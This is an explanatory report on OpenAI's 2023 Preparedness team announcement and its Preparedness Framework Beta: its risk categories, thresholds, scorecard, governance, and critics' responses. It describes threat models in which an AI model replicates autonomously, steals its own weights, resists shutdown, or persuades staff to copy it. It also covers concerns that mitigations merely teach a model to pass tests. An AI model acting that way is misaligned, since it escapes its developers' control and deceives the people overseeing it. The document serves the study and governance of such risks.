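# OpenAI's October 2023 "Frontier Risk and Preparedness" Post and the Preparedness Team's Mandate

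## What OpenAI announced on 26 October 2023

On 26 October 2023, OpenAI published "Frontier risk and preparedness", a short post announcing a new team to guard against catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. The team was called Preparedness and led by Aleksander Madry, a professor of computing at MIT. OpenAI also invited job applications and promised a written policy, the Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP), on how it would test its models for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. It released that policy in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's later rules on which models it may release grew out of the October post.

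### The setting

The date had a lot to do with politics. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies, which Ee and O'Brien list in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The full text is in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies agreed to test major new models for several dangers, including whether they could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or copy themselves. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

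Britain was to host the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Ministers had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI (2023) responded with a long paper, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, which has the same date as the post and contains much of the detail the post lacks.

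The post defines frontier models as those that will "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this excludes GPT-4, the best model OpenAI had released by then. But the post also asks how dangerous frontier systems are "now", which suggests that some already exist. The UK government used a looser definition that also includes models that only match the best existing ones.

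A capability evaluation here tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Red teaming means simulating the behaviour of bad actors to find a system's flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) commits a developer to scaling or releasing models further only if protective measures are in place. The research group METR first proposed the idea, as OpenAI later acknowledged, and the rival developer Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

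OpenAI avoided the RSP label for its own policy. It explained in the summit paper that a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through a better algorithm, and that it wanted rules that would cover such a jump whatever the cause.

### The text of the post

OpenAI began by asking how dangerous frontier systems are when people misuse them, now and in the future. It then asked how it could build a robust framework for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against dangerous capabilities, and what someone who stole a frontier model's weights might do with them.

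The question about theft is the least obvious of these. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Those controls don't apply to a thief who has the weights, and the UK government warned that users of a stolen model may be able to remove its safety mitigations. A model that looks harmless behind OpenAI's interface could therefore be dangerous on someone else's machine, and testing it only with its safeguards in place would miss that danger.

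The team's job was to "tightly connect" capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming. It covered models from those of the near future to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. OpenAI wanted the team to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks. Forecasting is the most demanding of these tasks because it means estimating a danger before the model that poses it exists. Mądry (2023) wrote in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, prepared for a US Senate forum that December, that the aim was to develop safety and security measures ahead of time.

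OpenAI named four categories of risk in the post and explained none of them. The summit paper helps here, because OpenAI described in it how testers had probed GPT-4 for similar dangers before its release:

- Individualized persuasion. A model fits its arguments or lies to one person, for example to talk an employee into handing over a password. Testers found that GPT-4 could draft realistic messages of this sort if it had background knowledge about the target, though it struggled to list targets in the first place.
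- Cybersecurity. A model finds a flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code and did poorly at building working attacks.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model helps somebody work out why an attempt to make a biological weapon is failing. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to produce such weapons, but it shortened testers' research, in some cases by several hours.
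- Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A model copies itself to other computers, obtains the money or computing power to keep running, and adjusts to obstacles without human help. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tried early versions of GPT-4 on a task of this kind, and they were ineffective at it.

Individualized persuasion is the only one of the four risk categories without a clear counterpart in the July commitments, so OpenAI added it on its own.

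The RDP was to set out OpenAI's approach to rigorous capability evaluations and monitoring, create "a spectrum of protective actions" for different degrees of danger, and establish a governance structure for accountability and oversight during development. OpenAI intended the policy to add to its existing safety work, before and after a model's release.

### What the post left open

The post does not define "catastrophic". It gives no thresholds, no date for the RDP and no budget, and it does not give the team power to stop a release.

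The team's early job advertisement, which survives in RemoteAI's *National Security Threat Researcher*, slightly narrows the first of these gaps. It refers to misuse whose impact could be "catastrophic (not necessarily existential)", so the team's mandate included disasters well short of human extinction. People outside the company could not tell how far short until OpenAI published a definition in December.

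The UK government had just said that a good scaling policy might include risk thresholds fixed in advance, particular mitigations for each threshold, and preparations to pause if those mitigations were not in place. The thresholds would be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI's phrase, "a spectrum of protective actions", was much less specific. It could have covered a pause, but OpenAI did not commit to one. But the company was still only announcing the team that would write the policy, and thresholds set before the tests existed would have been guesswork. The lack of a deadline for the policy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have set a date without any research, although the wait turned out to be less than eight weeks.

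The post gave no budget for Preparedness. In July, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had promised OpenAI's new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, and set it the goal of solving the control of superintelligent AI within four years. But half a dozen people familiar with that team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to 20%, and one said that there were never clear metrics for calculating the share. A published figure guarantees little, but this one at least let outsiders ask what had happened to the computing power, which they could not do for Preparedness.

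OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board that could stop a release. Either company needed the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain level of capability, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI planned to use lessons from the GPT-4 review in designing its new policy, but did not explain how the board and the Preparedness team would share decisions. According to the job advertisement, the team reports directly to the company's chief technology officer, which gives it access to senior leadership but does not by itself give it the power to stop a release.

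### Madry and the three safety teams

Madry (Mądry in the Polish spelling) came from academic machine learning. A March biography for US Congress (2023) lists him as Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing at MIT, director of the university's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of its AI Policy Forum. Much of his research concerns robustness, or whether a model still works when someone tampers with its inputs to fool it. His MIT page includes the paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. This research is a sensible background for the job, since people in the field routinely attack their own systems and measure what breaks.

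Madry joined OpenAI in May 2023, on leave from MIT. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats*, took the date from his LinkedIn page, which listed him as "head of Preparedness" from then. He may have added the title later, but the date suggests that OpenAI planned the team before the July commitments. OpenAI was still assembling the team in October, when DIGIT found two open positions, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. Madry led the team until 2024, when OpenAI moved him to other work.

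In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk on 9 December, Madry (2023) gave the clearest account of where the team fit among OpenAI's safety teams. He described safety as a spectrum. At one end, people exploit OpenAI's systems to do harm, which the Safety Systems team tried to prevent. At the other end, AI systems themselves harm people, which was Superalignment's responsibility. Preparedness covered the middle, which Madry described as "bad people doing bad things with AI".

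Misuse by bad actors appears twice on that spectrum. Preparedness differs from Safety Systems mainly in its time frame. Madry wanted to know how what bad actors can do with AI changes as the technology improves, including through progress by developers other than OpenAI. A chart that OpenAI published later that month, which The Decoder reproduced, divides the teams' work by type of model, with current models assigned to Safety Systems, frontier models to Preparedness, and superintelligent models to Superalignment.

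The choice between these two ways of dividing the work matters for autonomous replication, because a model could copy itself to other machines and resist being shut down without anyone misusing it. The UK government classed this danger under "controllability", along with the ways a model might act against the wishes of both its users and its developers. OpenAI described the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 as a check for "power-seeking behavior", which belongs at Superalignment's end of Madry's spectrum. Yet Madry included "model autonomy" among his team's four categories in the same talk. In the summit paper, OpenAI likewise introduced the team as a response to "potential misuse" but put autonomous replication on its list two sentences later.

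Part of the conflict is only apparent. A criminal could set a self-copying model to run a fraud that restarts elsewhere whenever the police seize a server. The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) gave this as one reason for tracking autonomy, alongside the concern that a model needs autonomy to steal its own weights. The test is also much the same in both cases, because evaluators can find out whether a model can replicate without settling who would want it to.

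Madry's slogan causes trouble when it is applied to protection. Refusing requests, monitoring accounts and banning users can counter a dangerous user, but they do little against a model that is itself acting against its developer. In October OpenAI had told the Preparedness team to "protect against" autonomous replication, while Superalignment was responsible for research on aligning AI with human intent. OpenAI did not explain which team would act if a replication test came back positive. The slogan was probably a simplification for a short talk, and the list of categories is a better guide to the team's remit. OpenAI has since resolved the question in favor of the list. Its 2026 job page, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, covers loss of control and misalignment as well as misuse.

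### The Preparedness Challenge

In the same post, OpenAI launched a contest that covered only misuse. The company offered $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of its models through a programming interface, to each of up to ten top entries. It would also publish novel ideas and look for recruits among the best contenders. The contest was intended partly to find dangers OpenAI's own staff had not thought of, or "unknown unknowns", a phrase Madry used several times in his talk.

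OpenAI's *Preparedness Challenge* entry form stayed open until 31 December 2023. It asked entrants to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to OpenAI's tools for transcription, speech, image reading and image generation, and to propose the most unusual misuse that was still probable and potentially catastrophic. In OpenAI's example, an attacker uses GPT-4 and the voice tools to trick staff at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware that shuts down the power grid. Another question asked entrants to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team. The form left little room for concerns about a model escaping on its own initiative.

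OpenAI later added the contest results to the web page that carries the October post, so a reader can easily mistake the two for one text. A press-release copy of OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* ends with the call for entries and includes nothing about winners.

In the added passage, OpenAI reported hundreds of submissions in half a dozen languages. It graded them on technical rigor, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. The company announced ten winners and listed nine, on topics including financial stability, medical care, aviation, private information, and extortion. Roughly 70% of all entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive, through online radicalization, polarization, or political influence.

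That 70% is weak evidence about which danger was greatest. The form gave entrants voice and image tools and an example that depended on deceiving people, so many would have chosen persuasion anyway. None of the nine listed topics mentions radicalization, polarization or political influence, which is roughly what one would expect when graders reward uniqueness and most entrants have had the same idea.

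## How the promised policy became the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared on 18 December, 53 days after the October post, which had promised the policy under a different name. It is 27 pages long and specifies most of what the post had left open, including what counts as a catastrophe and who can stop a release.

### The change of name

The summit paper that OpenAI published alongside the October post exists in two wordings. In the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, OpenAI calls its policy "a Preparedness Framework rather than a Responsible Scaling Policy", because a model's abilities can jump without much more scale. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a 31 October post by Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the same sentence with "a Risk-Informed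 Development Policy" instead. Microsoft's own summit paper also referred to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy".

OpenAI almost certainly edited its page later, though the archived copy still has the October date. The edit may have been incomplete, since one passage lists "autonomy" among the risks while another still has the October term, "autonomous replication and adaptation". A web copy of Microsoft's paper, collected in October 2024, uses another name for OpenAI's policy, "Responsible Development Policy", which could be an edit or a mistake.

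The argument about scale is the same in both versions, so the change has little effect on the substance. Still, anyone who reads only the edited page will conclude that OpenAI had already chosen the name in October. The new name also did little to distinguish the policy from its rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* treated Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's framework as the same kind of policy and used "Preparedness Framework" as the term for both.

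Just before the summit, outside researchers Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' safety policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government. OpenAI got 74% and Anthropic 82%. OpenAI lost points mainly because it had not yet published its promised policy. The reviewers wanted to know whether the policy would include the thresholds, mitigations and pause preparations that the government had suggested.

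### A forerunner at Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI already had some experience with this kind of rule through the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, two years before Anthropic published its RSP. For each review, the two companies' teams documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model's safety within a product, where the company could add safeguards.

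OpenAI noted in the summit paper that the board had some features often discussed in connection with RSPs. The board focused on the most capable systems, relied heavily on adversarial testing, and explicitly considered alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. But neither company said how capable a model had to be to need the board's approval, so outsiders could not tell which future models the board would cover.

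The Preparedness Framework keeps the idea that a capability threshold should trigger a review, and extends it to training, which the joint board did not control. But OpenAI did not mention the board in the Beta. In December, as in October, it was unclear how a Microsoft veto would fit with OpenAI's own decision process.

### November and the Senate statement

On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Information reported that Madry and two other senior researchers resigned that night. Madry returned when the company reinstated Altman five days later, according to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*.

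By 6 December the policy had its new name. In his statement for the Senate forum that day, Mądry wrote that OpenAI was "currently developing our Preparedness Framework". He listed five elements, which reappear in the Beta in nearly the same words:

- tracking catastrophic risk through evaluations
- looking for "unknown unknowns"
- setting safety baselines
- giving the Preparedness team the technical work
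- creating an internal advisory body

In the statement, Madry promised thresholds that would trigger changes to security, development and deployment, but he left out the hardest parts of the policy, which were where the thresholds would lie and who would make the final decision. OpenAI may not have settled those points yet, or it may have been saving them for the launch twelve days later.

### Risk categories and levels

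In the Beta, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people, without specifying how many. The definition includes threats to human survival but is not limited to them.

The Preparedness Framework kept the four risk categories from October but renamed and broadened two of them. "Individualized persuasion" became "persuasion", which also covers articles and other content written for a mass audience. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became "model autonomy", which also covers AI research. OpenAI worried that a model able to do such research by itself could set off runaway self-improvement.

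Each category has four levels. At "low", a model adds little to what people can already do with textbooks, search engines or ordinary software. The table condenses OpenAI's definitions of the other three.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by a factor of two | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack from a goal alone |
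| CBRN | Gives experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or meaningfully helps someone with basic training to make a known one | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone make a known one, or does the full laboratory work through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Persuades as well as "a country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
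| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended machine learning work on a real codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild with minimal instruction, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

In October, replication was a category of its own. The Beta replaced it with a broader category, "model autonomy", in which replication is one of three separate ways to reach "critical". A model that can copy itself and survive therefore falls under the strictest rules in the document. A model that can only acquire resources, for instance by renting a server, is at "medium", and OpenAI may release it. The "high" level is about AI research, and a model could reach it without being able to replicate.

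OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said the list was almost certainly incomplete. The Preparedness team therefore had to keep looking for unknown unknowns and argue for adding a category when it found a new risk. OpenAI also said that its thresholds, from "medium" to "critical", were speculative and that it expected to refine them.

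### Evaluations and the scorecard

In the October post, OpenAI promised "rigorous" capability evaluations and monitoring. In the Beta, their results go into a scorecard that rates every category twice, before and after safety measures.

For the first rating, testers look for the worst the model can do without mitigations. They write prompts suited to the task and fine-tune (further train) versions of the model for the particular misuse they are studying. For the second rating, they run the same evaluations on a version with its safeguards. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents could therefore score "high" before mitigation and "low" after it. The pre-mitigation score is the relevant one if someone steals the weights.

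OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that also counts gains from better algorithms. Anthropic had set its threshold at a fourfold increase. If a new model uses sixteen times the effective compute of the last one tested, OpenAI's rule requires about four rounds of tests, compared with two under Anthropic's.

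Shorter steps between tests help if abilities grow unevenly. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's plan to test at fixed intervals but worried that Anthropic assumed abilities would grow too smoothly between them. OpenAI reduced that danger by testing more often, and it added "major algorithmic breakthrough" as a separate trigger, turning the summit paper's argument about sudden jumps into a testing rule.

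The scorecard was a mock-up. OpenAI wrote that its entries did not reflect real evaluations, and it printed "X%" and "Y%" in place of results. One sample test measures whether cybersecurity professionals find fewer than X% more bugs with a GPT model's help. Others measure whether a model can write a phishing email that gets employees to hand over their login details, buy server space, or talk OpenAI's staff into copying its weights.

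These are sensible things to measure, and the examples are much more concrete than anything in the October post. But the cut-offs are missing as well as the results. If the professionals had found 30% more bugs, nobody outside OpenAI could have said whether the model still counted as "low". Madry had told senators that he wanted to move the debate from hypothetical scenarios to measurements, and the Beta provided a format for reporting measurements before there were any to report. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI later published findings with its major models from GPT-4o on.

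The sample scorecard includes a row for "unknown unknowns", rated "low" before and after mitigation. OpenAI gave no scale for this row, and it is hard to see how anyone could rate a danger that nobody has identified.

### Three safety baselines

The "spectrum of protective actions" from October turned into three rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines.

- Security. If a model reaches "high" before mitigation in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must have hardened its security by the time the model gets there. It might restrict access to a short list of named people, or run the model only in closely controlled environments.
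- Deployment. OpenAI may release a model only if every category is at "medium" or below after mitigation.
- Development. OpenAI may develop a model further only if every category is at "high" or below after mitigation. Work that makes the model safer can continue regardless.

The security rule responds to the October post's question about stolen weights, and it rightly depends on the score before mitigation. It also makes forecasting important, because measures such as better security take time to put in place. OpenAI wanted early warnings for this reason, since a company that waited for a bad test result could be months late.

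OpenAI defined deployment as release for "external impact", so the second rule does not cover use by the company's own staff. OpenAI cannot release a model to customers if it stays at "high" after mitigation, but can keep training it. For a model at "critical" before mitigation, the company also required dependable evidence that it would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Madry's slogan about bad people doing bad things with AI does not cover this case of a model acting on its own initiative.

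The Beta does fairly well against the questions from Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. It sets thresholds in advance and specifies how far mitigations must reduce the risk at each one, while leaving the choice of mitigations mostly open. It also contains a conditional pause, since OpenAI must stop developing a model that it cannot bring below "critical". However, it lacks preparation for that pause. Anthropic had promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop training. OpenAI made no such promise in the Beta, where it described pausing as a last resort.

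### Who decides

The October post promised a governance structure, which the Beta sets out. The Preparedness team sends a monthly report to a new Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's leadership and the board of directors. The SAG, whose members come from across the company, assesses the evidence. Its chair then forwards the case to the leadership with proposed next steps. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

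Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) after consulting the board, and membership rotates yearly. The group only advises, and OpenAI specified that leadership can act without it, so the SAG cannot "filibuster". If a severe risk develops quickly, the Preparedness team can ask the group to handle its report urgently. Changes to the framework follow the same steps as any other decision, so the people bound by the thresholds can also change them, subject to the board.

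The team still had no power to stop a release, but the directors now received its findings without having to ask. How much this helped depended on the directors, and there were few of them in December. IBJ reported that three of the four board members who had fired Altman had stepped down and that OpenAI was still choosing replacements.

According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), published on launch day, the Preparedness team had only four people, including Madry, who hoped to expand it to between 15 and 20. The team was to run or coordinate tests for risks ranging from hacking to nuclear weapons, forecast how those risks would change, and report every month. Other teams at OpenAI would help, and Madry had begun talks with outside bodies, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

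OpenAI added two checks that the October post had not mentioned. Independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The SAG would also call for safety drills, recommended at least once a year, so that staff could practise responding to an emergency. OpenAI wanted the drills to take account of "the pressures of our business or our culture".

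### A persuasive model, from report to release

OpenAI ended the Beta with two hypothetical cases. In the simpler one, the Preparedness team's monthly report raises a newly trained model's persuasion rating before mitigation to "high". By OpenAI's definition, a model with this rating can persuade people as well as a "country-wide change agent", presumably a politician or campaigner who can shift opinion across a nation.

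The SAG's chair accepts the evidence, and two baselines take effect. OpenAI cannot release the model until mitigations lower its persuasion risk to "medium", and it must protect the weights from those who would most want them, probably foreign disinformation groups. The third baseline does not apply because the model is not at "critical", so development continues.

The Preparedness team then consults other teams and draws up a mitigation plan. The SAG agrees to the plan, and its chair passes it to leadership for a final decision. The board also receives all the documents. Leadership accepts the rating and the plan, and the board does not overrule the decision.

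The team keeps testing both versions of the model for the rest of its development. The unprotected version stays at "high" and the protected one at "medium". An outside auditor confirms this, and OpenAI clears the model for release. A "high" rating without protections therefore doesn't rule out release, and the released model may have the same underlying ability to persuade as the version rated "high".

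Everyone in this story agrees, so it gives little indication of what would happen if the SAG and the chief executive disagreed. OpenAI also did not say which mitigations had worked. This omission matters because the Beta elsewhere suggests that limiting a release to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation. Such a limit might well reduce the danger, but it would not make the model less persuasive, and the second rating is supposed to come from rerunning the same persuasion tests. OpenAI did not explain how the score would reflect a change in who may use the model.

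OpenAI stated without conditions in the main text that independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations, but the audit in the worked example takes place "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

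## What early readers hoped and doubted

People who commented on Preparedness in October had little more to judge than a short post and the summit paper. They argued mostly about OpenAI's motives and how much power the new team would have. In December they had 27 pages of rules, and the argument shifted to whether the rules were strict enough.

### A welcome step

One of the warmest responses to the October post came from inside OpenAI. A user named leopold posted a recruiting notice for the Preparedness team on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. His profile lists OpenAI's Superalignment team, so he was almost certainly Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on that team.

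He expected Preparedness to become one of OpenAI's most important teams for reducing the risks of AGI, and urged people who "really get AGI risk" to apply. He said the team would also coordinate "AGI preparedness", including working out what protective measures were needed. He called the RDP "our version of an RSP", though OpenAI avoided the term "RSP" in its summit paper. A colleague's recruiting notice is weak evidence that the team would succeed, but it suggests that at least one safety researcher elsewhere in the company expected Preparedness to deal with more than misuse.

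Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety policies closely, read the Beta when it came out in December and called it "a good day for AI safety". He thought it was too early to celebrate an unfinished policy, but he expected to be happy with the final version.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was also pleased with the Beta, which exceeded his expectations. He liked that OpenAI would judge a model by its riskiest category, so that a low risk score for persuasion could not offset a high one for hacking. He also liked the scores before mitigation, partly because they give some hint of what competitors' models, including those with downloadable weights, might soon be able to do. And he welcomed the board's right to reverse decisions because it gave the directors an option other than firing the chief executive, which they had tried a month earlier.

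He would have liked real scores instead of the mock-up, and offered his own guesses. He rated GPT-4 "medium" for cybersecurity, "low" for persuasion and just short of "medium" for autonomy. If he was right about cybersecurity, GPT-4 was already one level below the rating at which the Beta forbids release.

Tejal Patwardhan of the Preparedness team praised OpenAI for shipping "so hard on safety". Zvi wasn't ready to go that far, but he thought the Beta version of the Preparedness Framework was a large move in the right direction, especially if OpenAI honored its spirit. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of a later version, he wrote that he still stood by essentially everything in his analysis of the Beta.

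Slightly later, the Federation of American Scientists made the best argument for taking the Beta seriously by describing some of OpenAI's promises as costly signals. One was to test versions of a model fine-tuned to bring out the worst it can do. Such tests take money and time and can only make a model look more dangerous, so a company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to promise them.

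### Whether anyone would listen

A commenter on the recruiting notice asked whether anyone in senior management would listen and halt OpenAI's AGI research if the Preparedness team concluded in a year or two that halting it was the best way to reduce AGI risk. If not, the commenter wrote, the team could turn out to be corporate "safety-washing", where the company has already decided what to do and the safety team is "just along for the ride".

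leopold answered a comment about job openings in the same thread but not this one, and the commenter later complained about still waiting for a reply. His silence proves little, since a researcher on another team could hardly commit OpenAI's management to anything. But the October post did not answer the question either.

One commenter in the thread argued that it is good in itself for a company to pay people to study the effects of its technology. The same commenter thought the question of stopping was moot, because other developers could continue if one stopped, and no single company could solve that problem.

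The questioner accepted neither point. They argued that money for safety could just be part of the marketing budget, and that safety staff who cannot slow anything down are useless. As for the competitors, the questioner imagined OpenAI announcing that AGI was far too risky, ending its research and inviting audits to prove it. Investors, employees, politicians and the public would then press the other developers to stop too.

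That view seems too optimistic about the competitors and too harsh on the research. A team without a veto can still find out that a model is dangerous, and governments and other developers can use its findings if the company publishes them. The point about competitors is a serious objection to a permanent halt by OpenAI alone, but a much weaker one to holding back one dangerous model for six months. The team was likely to face decisions of that size first.

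Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether OpenAI's leaders were sincere. The questioner argued that anyone who took extinction seriously would not let money or status outweigh it, so the leaders were either lying or deceiving themselves. Another commenter called this a false choice, because people can sincerely believe that advancing AI is the best way to reduce existential risk. The questioner saw no practical difference between that belief and ignoring the danger. But the difference matters for the original question, because people who sincerely hold that view, unlike people who are lying, might change course if the evidence went against them.

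A commenter on *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a copy of the notice on another forum, expressed a milder version of the doubt. The commenter was surprised that OpenAI had given the policy to such a specialized team. They thought the central part of an RSP was a set of big commitments, which might mean that a company stops scaling for months or years. They hoped OpenAI would give the team enough power to write a strong RSP.

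OpenAI's answer came in December, but press coverage was inconsistent about who held the veto. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) assigns it to the team in the headline but correctly assigns it to the board in the first sentence. In the online discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, one participant credited OpenAI as the first leading developer to promise its board specific information or powers beyond firing the chief executive. Another pointed out that Anthropic had already promised to share its test results with its board and to seek the board's approval for changes to its policy.

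Zvi thought the decision process had a basic flaw in treating decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. He wanted the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky releases and over further training past a checkpoint. Any of them could also halt work immediately in an emergency. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986. The engineers could advise against the launch but not forbid it, and the people who decided were under political pressure.

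Zvi's asymmetry is reasonable, because a company can reverse a needless delay but may not be able to undo the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Still, four vetoes would cause some needless delays, and OpenAI had deliberately avoided giving its advisers the means to block a decision. Zvi also wanted outsiders on the advisory group, and asked how OpenAI would make sure the directors felt able to use their power. This was more than a theoretical worry, because the directors had used their strongest power in November by firing Altman, and he was back within five days. Madry told IBJ that despite the "turbulence" he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously.

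A participant in the December discussion saw Microsoft as another possible gap. If OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft, and Microsoft could release them by itself, even an excellent policy at OpenAI would not keep a dangerous model off the market. Someone replied that the two companies' deal did not cover AGI. But OpenAI defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and a model could become very dangerous before it reached that point.

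### Too weak for the danger

On 31 October, before the summit, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that none of the policies companies had submitted to the UK government was close to adequate. These included OpenAI's summit paper, which promised an RDP. He thought any technical work towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk, so no developer could scale responsibly, and the world needed an indefinite pause.

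Soares saw some value in companies noting the conditions under which they would stop. But he thought developers should hold off on scaling unless they had a strong reason to continue, rather than scale unless something went wrong. He also asked what would happen if a leading company's tests showed that it could not safely continue while smaller groups were not far behind. He wanted governments to plan for that, and independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was imposing on everyone else.

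Among policies he considered inadequate, Soares ranked OpenAI's second, behind Anthropic's and well ahead of DeepMind's. Matthew Gray, who had read the submissions more closely, rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal. Both rated OpenAI higher than Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had, who placed it roughly level with DeepMind and Microsoft. But those reviewers were checking the submissions against the government's list, not judging whether the policies were good. Gray credited OpenAI for admitting that current methods of aligning AI, which depend on human supervision, would fail for systems much smarter than people.

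Both rankings were provisional. Soares thought OpenAI might overtake Anthropic once it produced its RDP, and Gray said the comparison would mostly depend on that document, since only Anthropic had published such a policy.

One day after responding warmly to the Beta, Stein-Perlman wrote that he mostly retracted his praise. He still liked the structure and preferred the Beta to no policy at all, but he feared that the "high" and "critical" thresholds were far too high, so that a system could "very plausibly kill everyone" without reaching "critical" in any category. He called this a fatal flaw if true, and asked for counterarguments.

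One commenter took "high" to mean roughly the ability of a skilled professional, except in the autonomy category, and "critical" to mean superhuman ability. Many people already have professional skill at dangerous things, and the world has survived. Even this commenter thought the "high" level for persuasion was too demanding. To the commenter, "country-wide change agent" suggested Nelson Mandela or Barack Obama, and a capable negotiator or a politician with a good speechwriting team would have been a better threshold.

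The comparison with human professionals is useful for judging one conversation with one model, but a developer can cheaply run thousands of copies of a model at once. The world might not be able to cope with a hundred times as many expert hackers as it has now.

Zvi's objections were more detailed. He thought that "high" and "critical" were often so close together that a model might pass from one to the other with little warning:

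- In cybersecurity, Zvi would have called a model "critical" if it could exploit flaws in a majority of software, or even a substantial share, instead of all of it. He also described a model that lets many moderately skilled people carry out serious attacks, but only with repeated human help. It would fall short of "high", and he did not think it was obviously responsible to release it.
- For biological and other CBRN weapons, he saw little difference between helping someone with introductory training ("high") and helping anyone ("critical"). He guessed that a few billion people could get through the introductory material in six months with a textbook and GPT-4.
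- In persuasion, he wanted numbers: how many people a model can persuade, of what, and under what conditions.
- In autonomy, he considered all three routes to "critical" five-alarm fires. If a model can steal its own weights despite the developer's current security, OpenAI should worry that it has already done so.

In the sample scorecard, mitigations reduce a model's political persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. Zvi argued that if the model had simply learned to refuse political requests, its underlying ability would be intact. He suggested testing it on harmless tasks, such as persuading people to keep a gratitude journal, since a model that can do that can probably also persuade them to buy branded thank-you cards.

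A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post took the same worry further, arguing that if "mitigation" meant training a model against the tests until it stopped failing them, the plan would probably be worse than no plan because it would create false confidence. The commenter would have been reassured if OpenAI had promised to understand the dangerous behavior in full mechanistic detail and remove it by several independent methods. Others replied that mitigations differ, and that OpenAI could, for example, remove much of the relevant biology from a model's training data, though a more capable model might later work out what was missing. The Beta lists redacting training data as an option, alongside refusals and restricting access, but OpenAI did not commit to any of them.

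Zvi explained the difference with a scale on which "medium" is 2 and "high" is 3. He could accept a release if mitigations brought a model down to a solid 2.0, but not if OpenAI adjusted it until it scored 2.9. He also doubted that any small team of testers could discover everything that millions of users would get a released model to do, so he wanted the thresholds to allow for abilities the testers had missed.

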